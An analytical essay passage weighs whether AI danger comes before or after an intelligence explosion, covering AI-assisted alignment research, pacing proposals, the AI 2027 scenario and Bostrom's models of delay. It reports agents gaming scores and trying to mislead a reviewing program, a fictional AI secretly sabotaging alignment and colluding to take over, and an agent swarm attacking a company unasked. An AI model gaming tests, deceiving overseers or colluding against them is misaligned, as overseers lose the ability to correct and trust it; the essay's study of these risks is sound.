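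The argument about wisdom is that humanity may mature. Ord compares it to an adolescent who could acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad questions how much difference these virtues would make. If a country with 5% of the world's population merged with all the others, the new government would care about only twenty times as many people as the old one. He thinks this falls far short of what is needed, since the risk would have to fall two-hundredfold, from 20% to 0.1%. The comparison is rather loose, because a government that cared about twenty times as many people might reduce the risk by more or less than twentyfold. But he is right that neither Sagan nor Ord explains how wisdom would reduce risk so much and so soon.

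The economic argument starts from pollution. As countries industrialise, they often pollute more at first and then less, because richer people gain less from further consumption and have more to lose. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020) argued that existential risk could follow the same path, with rich societies spending more and more on safety. Thorstad thinks this is one of the best arguments for the time of perils. But in Aschenbrenner's model, risk comes from consumption, while people who fear AI or engineered diseases think it comes from technology. Safety research can also create risks, since a machine that could push asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it. And Aschenbrenner assumes that societies spend the best amount on safety, although each country would rather leave the expense to others.

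Someone who believes in the time of perils could answer that risk must have been very low for most of history, since humans have survived for about 3,000 centuries. If risk is high now, it has already changed once, and it is not obvious why a second change should be much less likely than the first. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats constant risk as the natural assumption, but it doesn't show that risk will fall far enough or soon enough to put humanity in the bottom left of the table.

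### Whether aligned superintelligence would end the danger

People worried about AI most often cite superintelligence as the reason to expect such a fall in risk. Greater wisdom or richer governments might reduce risk over centuries, but an aligned superintelligence might do it within a few years. It could design vaccines against new diseases, help people settle other planets so that no single disaster could kill everyone, and stop anyone from building a misaligned rival. Bostrom discusses the possibility that it could put one decision-maker in charge of the whole world. Thorstad mentions the argument from superintelligence in a note but sets it aside because it raises more questions about AI than he can answer in one paper. His doubts about wisdom and economics therefore don't address the main reason people give for expecting risk to fall.

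McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues almost by definition that an aligned superintelligence wouldn't itself be a danger and, being superintelligent, could eliminate all other dangers. Neither claim really follows. An aligned AI would be dangerous if its makers intended to conquer their neighbours, and some weapons might remain easier to use than to stop, however clever the defender. If two hostile governments each had an aligned superintelligence, each might use it to invent weapons against the other.

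A single decision-maker could prevent that, but only by creating the danger of lock-in. MIRI hoped to avoid this by ending the acute risk first and leaving permanent decisions until later. That would require whoever controlled the AI to use it for one narrow purpose and then give up most of the advantage. So aligned superintelligence would end the danger only if it could also hold off every rival, and its owners had good intentions and didn't use it to make themselves permanent rulers.

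The longtermist argument doesn't require anyone to be sure of this. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that superintelligence brings risk down to 0.1% after this century, and that otherwise it stays at 20% forever. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% would then gain about 2*v*, which is a tenth of the gain if the fall were certain but twenty times the gain if risk never fell. So even someone who thinks Thorstad is probably right about future risk could find that most of the value of reducing risk comes from the chance that he is wrong.

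A Singularity might also make later centuries much more valuable. Thorstad considers steady growth, in which the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, or a hundred times. At a constant risk of 20%, a 10% cut in this century's risk gains only 0.5*v* in the first case and 4.5*v* in the second. But if every later century were worth a million times as much as this one, perhaps because people had spread through space, the gain would be about 80,000*v* even if the risk never fell. Thorstad's result therefore depends on fairly gradual growth as well as on constant risk. Whether a century could be worth a million times as much as ours is largely a question about values.

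An intelligence explosion would probably be the most dangerous part of the time of perils, but it might also end that period by producing aligned superintelligence. Placing the danger before the Singularity is therefore misleading, unless "Singularity" means the transformed world that might follow the explosion.

### Which technology should come first

Bostrom argued that if superintelligence could remove other dangers, there is a case for building it before those dangers arrive. Suppose that advanced nanotechnology has a 5% chance of destroying humanity and superintelligence has a 10% chance, but an aligned superintelligence would make nanotechnology safe. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and its chance of doing so is 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%. If superintelligence comes first, the chance is 90%.

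Yudkowsky gave a similar reason for hurrying in the 1990s, when he expected superintelligence to turn out well. But hurrying also leaves less time for alignment. If hurrying raised the risk from superintelligence from 10% to 16%, the chance of survival would be 84%, lower than if nanotechnology came first.

McAleese compares the benefits and drawbacks of waiting, using Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk builds up for as long as humanity stays vulnerable, like the risk of an asteroid strike. A step risk comes with a particular event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. Using Ord's estimates, McAleese puts the existential risks from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at about 1 in 1,000 each per century, and the risk from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000. Together, these state risks add only about 0.003% for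 each year that humanity waits.

Waiting also gives alignment researchers more time. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. By these figures, a year's delay removes roughly 300 times as much risk as it adds.

Other new technologies make the comparison closer. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other dangers from future technology add up to about 8% this century, nearly as much as his 10% for AI. Spread evenly over the century, that 8% would add 0.08 percentage points a year, and waiting would still be better by a factor of about twelve. McAleese is more cautious, because these dangers might increase or turn out to be greater than the danger from AI, in which case building superintelligence sooner might reduce the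 total risk. Waiting could also let computers become so cheap that many more groups could build a superintelligence, some of them with no safety staff.

The result depends mostly on McAleese's guess about how much alignment research lowers the risk. If a year of research lowered it by only a twentieth of a percentage point, waiting would add more risk than it removed. Even if research helped as much as McAleese guesses at first, it would probably help less as researchers solved the easier problems, so a good argument for waiting ten years might not justify waiting a thousand.

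Differential technological development, Bostrom's term for slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, could also change the order without hurrying AI. Governments could restrict research that makes diseases more lethal, for example, while paying for better vaccines and more work on alignment. McAleese prefers this approach because it would give researchers more time without leaving humanity exposed to other new technologies. It would be hard to arrange, since countries would have to agree on which research is dangerous and then trust each other not to do it in secret.

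## Whether alignment could be solved during an intelligence explosion

The case for waiting usually assumes that people do alignment research at a fairly steady pace, so that a year's delay allows another year of research. This assumption would not hold during an intelligence explosion. There would be less time to solve alignment, but AI that did years of capability research in a few months might also do years of alignment research in the same period.

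### Two feedback loops

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith describes a race between two feedback loops. The capability loop is recursive self-improvement. In the safety loop, AI that people can already use safely helps them make the next, more capable AI safe to use. He thinks the safety loop has to either outpace the capability loop or give people the means to restrain it.

Carlsmith considers alignment research the most important safety work AI could do, but AI could also fix the security holes that an escaped system would use, forecast the dangers of a new model, or help rival governments check that each is keeping a treaty. MIRI's 2017 plan relied on one aligned system doing one decisive job, whereas Carlsmith expects safety to come from many smaller improvements, none of which has to be enough on its own.

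Suppose, to use invented numbers, that dangerous AI is three years of research away and adequate alignment is six. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, dangerous AI arrives after 0.3 years and alignment after 0.6, so alignment is still late. Now suppose that one of the six years consists of human judgment that nobody can hurry, such as deciding whether a new test measures honesty. Alignment then takes that full year plus a tenth of the other five, or 1.5 years.

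| | Dangerous AI | Adequate alignment | Alignment is late by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 3 years | 6 years | 3 years |
| Both ten times faster | 0.3 years | 0.6 years | 0.3 years |
| Both ten times faster, except one year of human judgment | 0.3 years | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Capability ten times faster, alignment twenty times | 0.3 years | 0.3 years | nothing |

If capability research needs three more years at its current pace and alignment research needs six, alignment research has to speed up at least twice as much as capability research to finish in time. If one of those six years is human judgment that can't be sped up, speeding up the rest may not be enough. If capability research goes twice as fast, it finishes in 1.5 years, and the other five years of alignment work have to go ten times faster to fit in the six months that the judgment leaves. If capability research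 goes three times as fast, it finishes in one year, and the judgment takes all of that time.

People could do that year of work before the speed-up starts. But if capability research continued at its ordinary pace during that year, two years of ordinary-pace research would remain before dangerous AI, and five before alignment was solved. Alignment research would then have to speed up two and a half times as much as capability research.

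On the same numbers, a delay could be shorter if it came once AI could speed up alignment research. Without AI's help, people would have to hold dangerous AI back for three years. With a tenfold speed-up, that falls to 0.3 years, or 1.2 if one of the three years is human judgment that AI can't speed up, provided that AI keeps doing alignment research during the delay. Carlsmith suggests that people might do best to save their restraint for a "sweet spot", when AI is capable enough to improve safety enormously but can't yet disempower humanity, given the defences people have built.

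Carlsmith isn't sure there will be a sweet spot in which AI is really useful for safety but can't yet take over. AI might gain both abilities at once, or it might pass through the sweet spot in a few weeks. Stopping there would be risky too, because the same systems could drive very rapid capability research if somebody told them to. It would also keep the AIs that help with safety from getting better. Carlsmith admits that people are right to be suspicious of anyone who races toward dangerous AI while promising to stop at the last moment. Slowing down earlier might give governments practice at doing so.

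It is probably optimistic to assume that AI would speed up alignment research as much as capability research. A capability researcher can often tell within minutes whether a program runs faster, but it's much harder to tell whether a model has become more honest or only better at seeming honest. Companies also earn more from capability than from alignment. Carlsmith worries that AI will be able to automate capability research well before safety research, and that companies will devote too little of the AI's time to safety. A commenter on his essay pointed out that humanity's survival depends on every developer, not just one. If four companies keep alignment ahead of capability and a fifth doesn't, the fifth may still cause a catastrophe.

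### Whether the helpers have to be aligned first

People who could trust AI to do their alignment research would seem to have solved much of the problem already. Carlsmith quotes Leahy and colleagues (2024), who call the plan an "ordering error" because people need alignment before they can use AI safely and effectively. He breaks the difficulty into three parts:

- People may not be able to tell good alignment research from bad. An AI with no bad intentions could report that its method removes deception when the method only makes deception harder to detect.
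- A misaligned AI might do excellent capability work and subtly bad safety work, since good safety work could lead people to change its goals.
- An AI clever enough to help might be clever enough to take over.

How circular the plan is depends on how much trust each job requires. People could let an AI they don't trust write a program that detects break-ins, because they could test the program. They would need far more trust to accept the AI's argument that a superintelligence will keep its goals, because they couldn't safely test that. If AI becomes useful well before it becomes dangerous, people can start with the jobs they can check and use the results to check harder ones. If the first useful help has to come from an AI that could already take over, they have no safe way to start. The circularity objection is decisive only in the second case, and nobody yet knows which case we are in.

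*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, expresses doubt that people can get AI to do their "alignment homework". It also rejects a plan to trick an AI with alien goals into rebuilding itself as a good one, because an AI able to do something that difficult could probably see through the trick. Carlsmith's plan involves no such trick, but it depends on catching an AI that is trying to fool its supervisors. According to Carlsmith, the leaders of MIRI thought in early 2024 that humans should make themselves smarter before attempting alignment. That would take a long time, and AI development would have to halt in the meantime.

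### Anthropic's test

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asked whether models that help build their successors could be as much help to alignment researchers. The company published a larger test in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), set agents running on the model Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known faults in language models:

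- agreeing with users who are wrong
- obeying harmful requests in disguise
- obeying instructions hidden in documents
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- revealing private information
- gaming a measure of success
- hiding uncertainty

Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour using it to train a small model, and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. It then posted the score where the other four could see it and tried again. Each test measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour the method closed. The score was the geometric mean of three to five tests, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third scored zero. The agents never saw the test questions and were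 not told about one further test.

The agents found methods that worked for all ten faults, and the improvements held on the secret test and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours of searching to do so. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%.

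The contest was unequal, so Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. The humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents scored roughly 150 methods for each fault and kept the best, whose score was bound to be partly luck. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own. This suggests that people were not contributing much to the search for methods, at least on problems like these.

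The methods may also have harmed the models' other abilities. A loose check disqualified any method that clearly did so. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 percentage points in five of them, yet all ten passed the check. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly by rerunning the same training in the hope of a luckier score, though in eight cases an agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. Chen and colleagues caught these attempts, and none produced a method they reported. But they note that the agents weren't trying hard to escape detection, so agents that tried harder might succeed.

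In most of the study a strong model aligned much weaker ones, whereas in an intelligence explosion each generation would have to align a stronger successor. In an early attempt at this, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align a version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the Opus model scored 65% on a simulated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging, but the two models were very close in ability, and a model can do well in an audit without having good goals.

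The agents sped up the part of alignment research that comes after people decide what counts as a fault and how to measure it. Choosing the tests is more like the year of human judgment in the example, and the study doesn't show how to speed that up. Nor can agents improve a score for a fault that nobody has noticed. Chen and colleagues expect harder faults to appear only after AI has worked by itself for days, so each trial would take days instead of half an hour. They worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability. If so, the safety loop would fall behind when people most needed it.

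### Whether AI would want a successor

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, illustrates the alignment problem that an AI would have with its own successor by imagining a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips. It builds a cleverer machine to collect steel, and the new machine starts taking apart the computers that the old one runs on. Copying its own goal into the successor may not help. If the goal is to maximise the paper clips that *I* make, then two machines with the same goal are rivals, and the cleverer one has a reason to get rid of the other. (Salib says that talk of what machines want or fear can be metaphorical here. The argument only requires them to act as if they had such motives.)

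Salib argues that much depends on the order in which AI acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising that a misaligned successor would be dangerous, and aligning that successor. An AI that can improve itself but doesn't see the danger may go ahead. One that sees the danger but can't yet align a successor has reason to wait. One that can do all three may go ahead safely, by its own standards. He thinks AI will probably recognise the danger early, since people of ordinary intelligence already do, and that aligning a successor will remain hard. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if AI gets to decide.

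AlexMennen made a similar remark in 2017, but added that an AI with an explicit description of its preferences could probably pass them on. Today's systems, like people, have no such description. Some kinds of self-improvement also carry little risk of changing an AI's goals, such as running on more computers or doing the same calculations faster. Salib's argument is therefore weaker against the speed explosion that Chalmers described than against an explosion that requires new minds.

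Bales and colleagues treat this as an objection to only one subgoal in the instrumental convergence thesis, self-improvement. An AI that refused to improve itself might still want money, computers and protection from being switched off. It could try to take over without an intelligence explosion, and it would have some reason to, since people might otherwise replace it with a successor it didn't choose.

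Even an AI that sees the danger of building a successor may decide to take the risk. Suppose it can achieve one unit of its goal by staying as it is, while a successor would achieve ten units if it had the same goal and none if it had a different one. Building the successor is then worth it, on average, if the chance of passing the goal on is above 10%. At 5%, the expected gain is half a unit, so the AI does better to wait. But if a rival is about to build a superintelligence that would leave the AI with only a tenth of a unit, building the successor becomes the better choice. Competition can therefore lead an AI to take a risk it would otherwise avoid, as it does with companies.

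Salib expects AI systems to handle this better than people, because recent work in game theory suggests that machines can cooperate more easily. For instance, they might all refrain from improving themselves if each could verify that the others were doing the same. That would reduce the risk of an explosion, but systems that can make such an agreement may also be able to agree on a takeover.

A company could also override a model's reluctance by retraining it. Reluctance would stop an explosion only if the model had the power to refuse openly or the skill to sabotage the work unnoticed. A model with that much skill might prefer to pass its own goals on to its successor and let the company believe it had followed instructions. So Salib's argument gives some reason to think AI is less likely to start an explosion by itself, but much less reason to doubt that people could order one, which is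 what companies are now working towards.

### Slowing the explosion down

In terms of the two loops, the controlled intelligence explosion that Muehlhauser and Salamon hoped for in 2012 is one in which alignment stays ahead of capability at every step. People can keep it ahead by speeding up alignment or slowing down capability. For years, the calls to slow down came mainly from people outside the AI companies. But by late July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies had signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier", 267 of them anonymously. Almost half of the signatories worked at Anthropic. Those who gave their names included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

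That September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Anthropic's own measurements that month showed no sustained doubling of its research speed, so "drastically" may be too strong. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the technology company Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, even if no worse aligned, could take over the entire internet.

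Amodei had thought that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because studying the simple models of the time to learn about the dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Carlsmith gives a similar reason for saving restraint until AI is useful for safety. Amodei proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company, common standards and limits on pace among companies in democracies, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments.

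His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published at the end of November, goes further and proposes a law that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the limit could be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successors. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exemption for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay. The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027.

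A compulsory wait between generations would limit how quickly new ones could appear. If every generation has to wait 90 days, there can be only about four a year. Even if each one doubled AI's ability and took no time to train, the gain over the year would be sixteenfold. With a 14-day wait, there could be 26 generations and a gain of about 67 million times. If training actually takes three months, a 90-day wait doubles the length of each cycle, while a 14-day wait adds only about 15%. Older models could keep doing capability research during the wait, so progress wouldn't stop.

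The exemption may matter more than the wait, because it lets each new model work on alignment before it works on capability. This is the kind of unequal speed-up that the example required. A model that made alignment research ten times faster could do about two and a half years of it in 90 days, as long as the work didn't have to wait for human judgment.

### Objections to pacing

Many critics want more. In The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), Congressman Ro Khanna calls for a ban on self-improving AI, while his colleague Ted Lieu asks Amodei to certify that Anthropic can switch its models off. Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently. A ban on self-improving AI would have to define self-improvement, since AI already writes most of Anthropic's code. Amodei's limit applies only to "full" self-improvement, in which a model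 builds its successor with no human involvement. It would not cover a case where an engineer spends an afternoon approving work that would have taken her a year, even though she may have little control over the result.

Amodei thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), replies that Amodei doesn't argue for his belief that AI can be built safely, or explain how Anthropic would find out it was wrong. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country joined. That is a good question, because a pause that included China would remove the first reason and leave only the other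 two. Mowshowitz also thinks evaluators haven't received all the access companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

Others distrusted the proposed slowdown. Freedom Bunker quotes the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, who complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. He also thinks large companies would write the rules to keep smaller ones out. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that President Trump called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". He found it odd that an industry's leaders would ask for rules that could bankrupt them. Expensive audits would favour rich companies, but a waiting period for only the most advanced models would mostly hurt the leaders and let others catch up, so it's hard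 to explain that part of the plan as a way to protect Anthropic's position.

Amodei's hardest problem is that careful companies fall behind. He calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A company that delays each new generation by 90 days loses a six-month lead after two generations if its rival doesn't delay. An American law would solve this problem among American companies but not between countries. Amodei therefore wants to keep advanced chips from China while negotiating with it, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026) reports. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described his first essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly, as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has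 Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026). The chip restrictions might gain the United States enough time to slow down, but they also give China a reason to distrust any offer to slow down together.

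## Who disputes that order, and on what grounds

Proposals to slow AI down assume that a dangerous period lies ahead and that more time would help people get through it. Not everyone accepts this. Some forecasters expect the intelligence explosion to come first and the danger to result from it, while others doubt there will be a single moment that the danger could precede or follow. Some people think delay is the real danger, and others expect no Singularity and consider the discussion a distraction.

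### The explosion first, then the danger

An AI has little to gain from attacking people while it still needs them to run power stations and build computers. The most detailed forecast based on this idea is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research. The story has two endings, and in the one below, OpenBrain keeps racing a Chinese rival.

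| Date in the story | System | Danger from the system itself |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | might manage to copy itself and survive if it escaped |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | programs better than any human and hides its failures, but isn't plotting |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | does AI research better than any human and secretly works against the company |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 | is superintelligent and could try a coup, but people could probably still switch it off |
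| Mid-2030 | Consensus-1 | kills almost everyone |

In the scenario "AI 2027", OpenBrain's algorithms are improving about fifty times faster by September 2027 than they would without AI. Agent-4 could try to escape but has no reason to, because if it keeps looking trustworthy, the company will let it design Agent-5, and it can make Agent-5 loyal to itself. Researchers become suspicious when Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks after they add random noise to it, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. But the evidence is circumstantial, a Chinese competitor is two months behind, and a committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

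Agent-5 also waits, giving politicians excellent advice, managing the construction of robot factories and making itself indispensable. The American and Chinese AIs then persuade their governments to replace both systems with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which the AIs have secretly designed to serve their own goals. By 2030 robots can run the economy without people. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gives the same reason for the date, which is that misaligned AI could move against humans once it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them.

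The order therefore depends on AI research being easier to automate than the rest of the economy. Software doesn't have to wait for factories or building permits, so an intelligence explosion could happen before much else changes. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes the result as a data centre full of superintelligences in an otherwise unchanged world.

This challenges the usual view less than it seems to. In the story, December 2027 is probably the last month when humans have a plausible chance of keeping control. Ord dates a catastrophe from the point of no return, so by his rule the catastrophe happens around then, although the deaths come two and a half years later. The vote that might have prevented it takes place in October, in the middle of the explosion. Kokotajlo and colleagues disagree with people who expect a catastrophe before any explosion, but they agree that alignment has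 to come before superintelligence.

A weaker system could still do terrible damage without taking over. In the AI 2027 scenario, outside testers find in July 2027 that Agent-3-mini, a cheaper model for the public, could guide amateurs through making a biological weapon. The government thinks that if terrorists stole it, there would be a significant chance of their destroying civilisation. Chinese spies had already stolen Agent-2 that February, so such a theft was possible, and the danger comes second in this scenario only because no terrorists steal Agent-3-mini.

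Kokotajlo and colleagues could answer that thieves would have little time, because their scenario takes nine months to go from Agent-3, the superhuman programmer, to superintelligence. But they also think the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster, so that year's progress might take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. If it took five years, their order would be much less secure.

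Eli Lifland and his co-authors on *AI 2027* have revised their dates several times. When they published the story, they thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible given how much detail it contained. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true.

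AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier again. These changes affect when an intelligence explosion might start, but they give no reason to think AI would become dangerous before or after it.

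### No single turning point

"Before" and "after" make sense only if there is an event to measure from. In "The Gentle Singularity" (2025), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed that the takeoff had already started but wouldn't feel dramatic, because people get used to each advance and then want the next one. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, likewise accepts that nobody may ever "launch" superintelligence, and that it could instead arrive through many small advances that companies release and the economy gradually absorbs.

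Several thresholds could count as the turning point. AI might become better than people at research, progress might accelerate by itself, AI might become able to resist being switched off, or people might stop making the decisions that matter. These could happen years apart and in almost any order. Each threshold is also blurry, because a system can excel at mathematics and still be unable to run a shop.

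"AI 2027" includes an intelligence explosion, but readers who agree about every event in it can still dispute whether the danger came before or after the Singularity, because they can disagree about which event to call the Singularity. The danger came afterwards if the Singularity dates from March 2027, when AI automates programming, but came first if it dates from 2030, when robots have transformed the world.

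A gradual change can still have a point of no return. As a rowing boat drifts towards a waterfall, the current gets stronger smoothly, but there is still a point beyond which the crew can't row back. They have to turn round before they reach it, whether or not they know exactly where it is.

People who reject the idea of a turning point can accept this and still give different advice. Since the crew can't see the place, they should keep checking whether they can still row upstream rather than plan to turn round at the last moment. A government could similarly test every year whether it could run its power grid and tax system without AI. This advice seems right, and it counts against waiting for a clear signal. It is still compatible with the more modest claim that some decisions about AI will be irreversible and that people have to get them right beforehand.

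### The Singularity as the remedy

Kurzweil thinks advanced AI is the best protection against most of the dangers humanity faces. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he keeps his old forecasts of human-level AI by 2029 and a Singularity by 2045, when he expects people to have expanded their intelligence a millionfold by merging with machines. He discusses engineered diseases, nanotechnology and misaligned AI, but he is cautiously optimistic because the technology that creates new threats also improves the defences, and because AI won't be a rival species if people merge with it.

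Kurzweil expects AI to reach human level in 2029 but doesn't expect people to connect their brains to computers until some time in the 2030s, so for several years there would be very capable machines that weren't part of anybody. He can answer that these machines would come out of human civilisation and would already be integrated into it. That makes them more likely to understand human values, but a machine can understand values without sharing them.

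Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022 and wants technology to advance as fast as possible. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, one of its founders, who posted as "Beff Jezos", argued that the universe tends to favour whatever captures and uses more energy, that markets and technology continue this process, and that people should speed it up instead of trying to control it. But a tendency in nature isn't a reason to help it along, and the same argument would favour helping tumours grow, since they also capture energy very effectively.

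The investor Marc Andreessen made a more practical case in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023). He argued that AI could prevent many deaths, so slowing it down means more people die. Yudkowsky used much the same argument in the 1990s. The argument is serious, but it is incomplete unless it also includes the people AI might kill.

Altman's essay is more cautious than its title suggests. He expects superintelligence to bring enormous benefits, but he wants people to solve the alignment problem before making superintelligence cheap and widely available. He keeps the usual order, though he sounds much less worried about alignment.

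### How much delay safety is worth

Bostrom has made the best-known calculations about delay, and they support opposite conclusions. "Astronomical Waste" (Bostrom, 2003) starts from the roughly 10 trillion stars in our supercluster of galaxies. If each could support 10 billion people, every second's delay in settling them loses more than 10 trillion potential lives. If computers there ran simulated minds instead, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

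Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though this looks like an argument for hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of what is possible, while extinction loses all of it. Suppose a settled future would last a billion years and be equally valuable throughout. Raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is then worth 1% of a billion years, or ten million years. That is why Bostrom says such an increase is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

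No one could safely wait ten million years. If natural disasters have a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity's prospects each century, as Ord estimates, humanity would have roughly a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through that period. The ten-million-year figure is a comparison of values, and it matters for the delays of years or decades that people could actually arrange. It also depends on the assumptions that future lives count as much as present ones, that creating more good lives makes the world better, and that humanity would be fairly safe once it had spread out. Thorstad's work on the time of perils casts doubt on the last assumption.

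Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone who cares mainly about people already alive would put more weight on speed, since those people have to survive long enough to benefit. He develops this view in a 2026 paper, where he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine changes radically.

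His first model is very simple. People today have an average of about 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing, everyone might face the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence immediately with a probability *x* of killing everyone then increases average life expectancy if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

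Bostrom also models how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. If a launch today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, and each year of research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth, the best time to launch in his model is after 9.4 years, when the risk has fallen to about 19%. Waiting longer would lead to more deaths than it prevents, because another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but during that year ordinary causes would kill about 2% of the people who would otherwise have lived through the launch.

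McAleese was more favourable to waiting, partly because he counted only dangers to humanity as a whole, a risk of about 0.003% a year. Bostrom counts every death, which makes a year's delay about 800 times as harmful.

The result also depends on how much people value the distant years of their own lives. The table below uses figures from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and assumes an initial risk of 50%. At a 3% discount rate, a year of life counts for about 3% less for each year it is postponed.

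| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | No discounting | 3% discounting | 3% discounting, and life afterwards is twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | never launch | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | wait 29.1 years | launch now |
| 10% | wait 9.4 years | wait 11.3 years | wait 6.7 years |
| 50% | wait 3.9 years | wait 3.9 years | wait 3.2 years |

The assumptions about value make only a modest difference in the bottom two rows, but they reverse the model's advice in the top two. If safety research is making little progress, that advice depends on how much people care about living for centuries.

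Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after general AI exists, because researchers could then test the real system and use it to help them. He therefore advises reaching general AI quickly, then pausing for perhaps months or a few years before using it widely, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly designed pause could do harm. If it came too early, people might refuse a later one that mattered more. It could also drive research underground, become a permanent ban, or create a computing overhang, so that AI advanced suddenly when the pause ended. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its lead to take precautions, since that pause ends by itself when a rival catches up, but at present any lead is only a few months.

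Pausing before deployment may not be safe. OpenBrain never releases Agent-4 to the public, but Agent-4 is already designing its successor and running the company's computer security. A pause would protect people from a system like this only if the company also stopped using it internally. Bostrom's model has a single launch, so it doesn't represent the danger from internal use.

### Whose lives count

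In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom says that Bostrom has influenced his views on AI as much as almost anyone, but he finds Bostrom's 2026 paper reckless. He objects that it leaves out future generations, whose importance Bostrom did so much to establish, and that it replaces people's actual preferences with a calculation of how long and how well they would live. Haggstrom thinks ordinary people wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of everyone dying in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, and would think it mad to be asked. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone takes such a risk.

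Using an average also creates a problem. Bostrom notes that the probability of doom could instead stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch that was certain to kill nine people in ten would then pass the first test if the tenth lived for 1,400 years, because the average would be 140 years, yet hardly anyone would accept it. Bostrom's later models give less weight to extra years in an already long life. This lowers the acceptable risk, but it is still higher than most people would probably accept.

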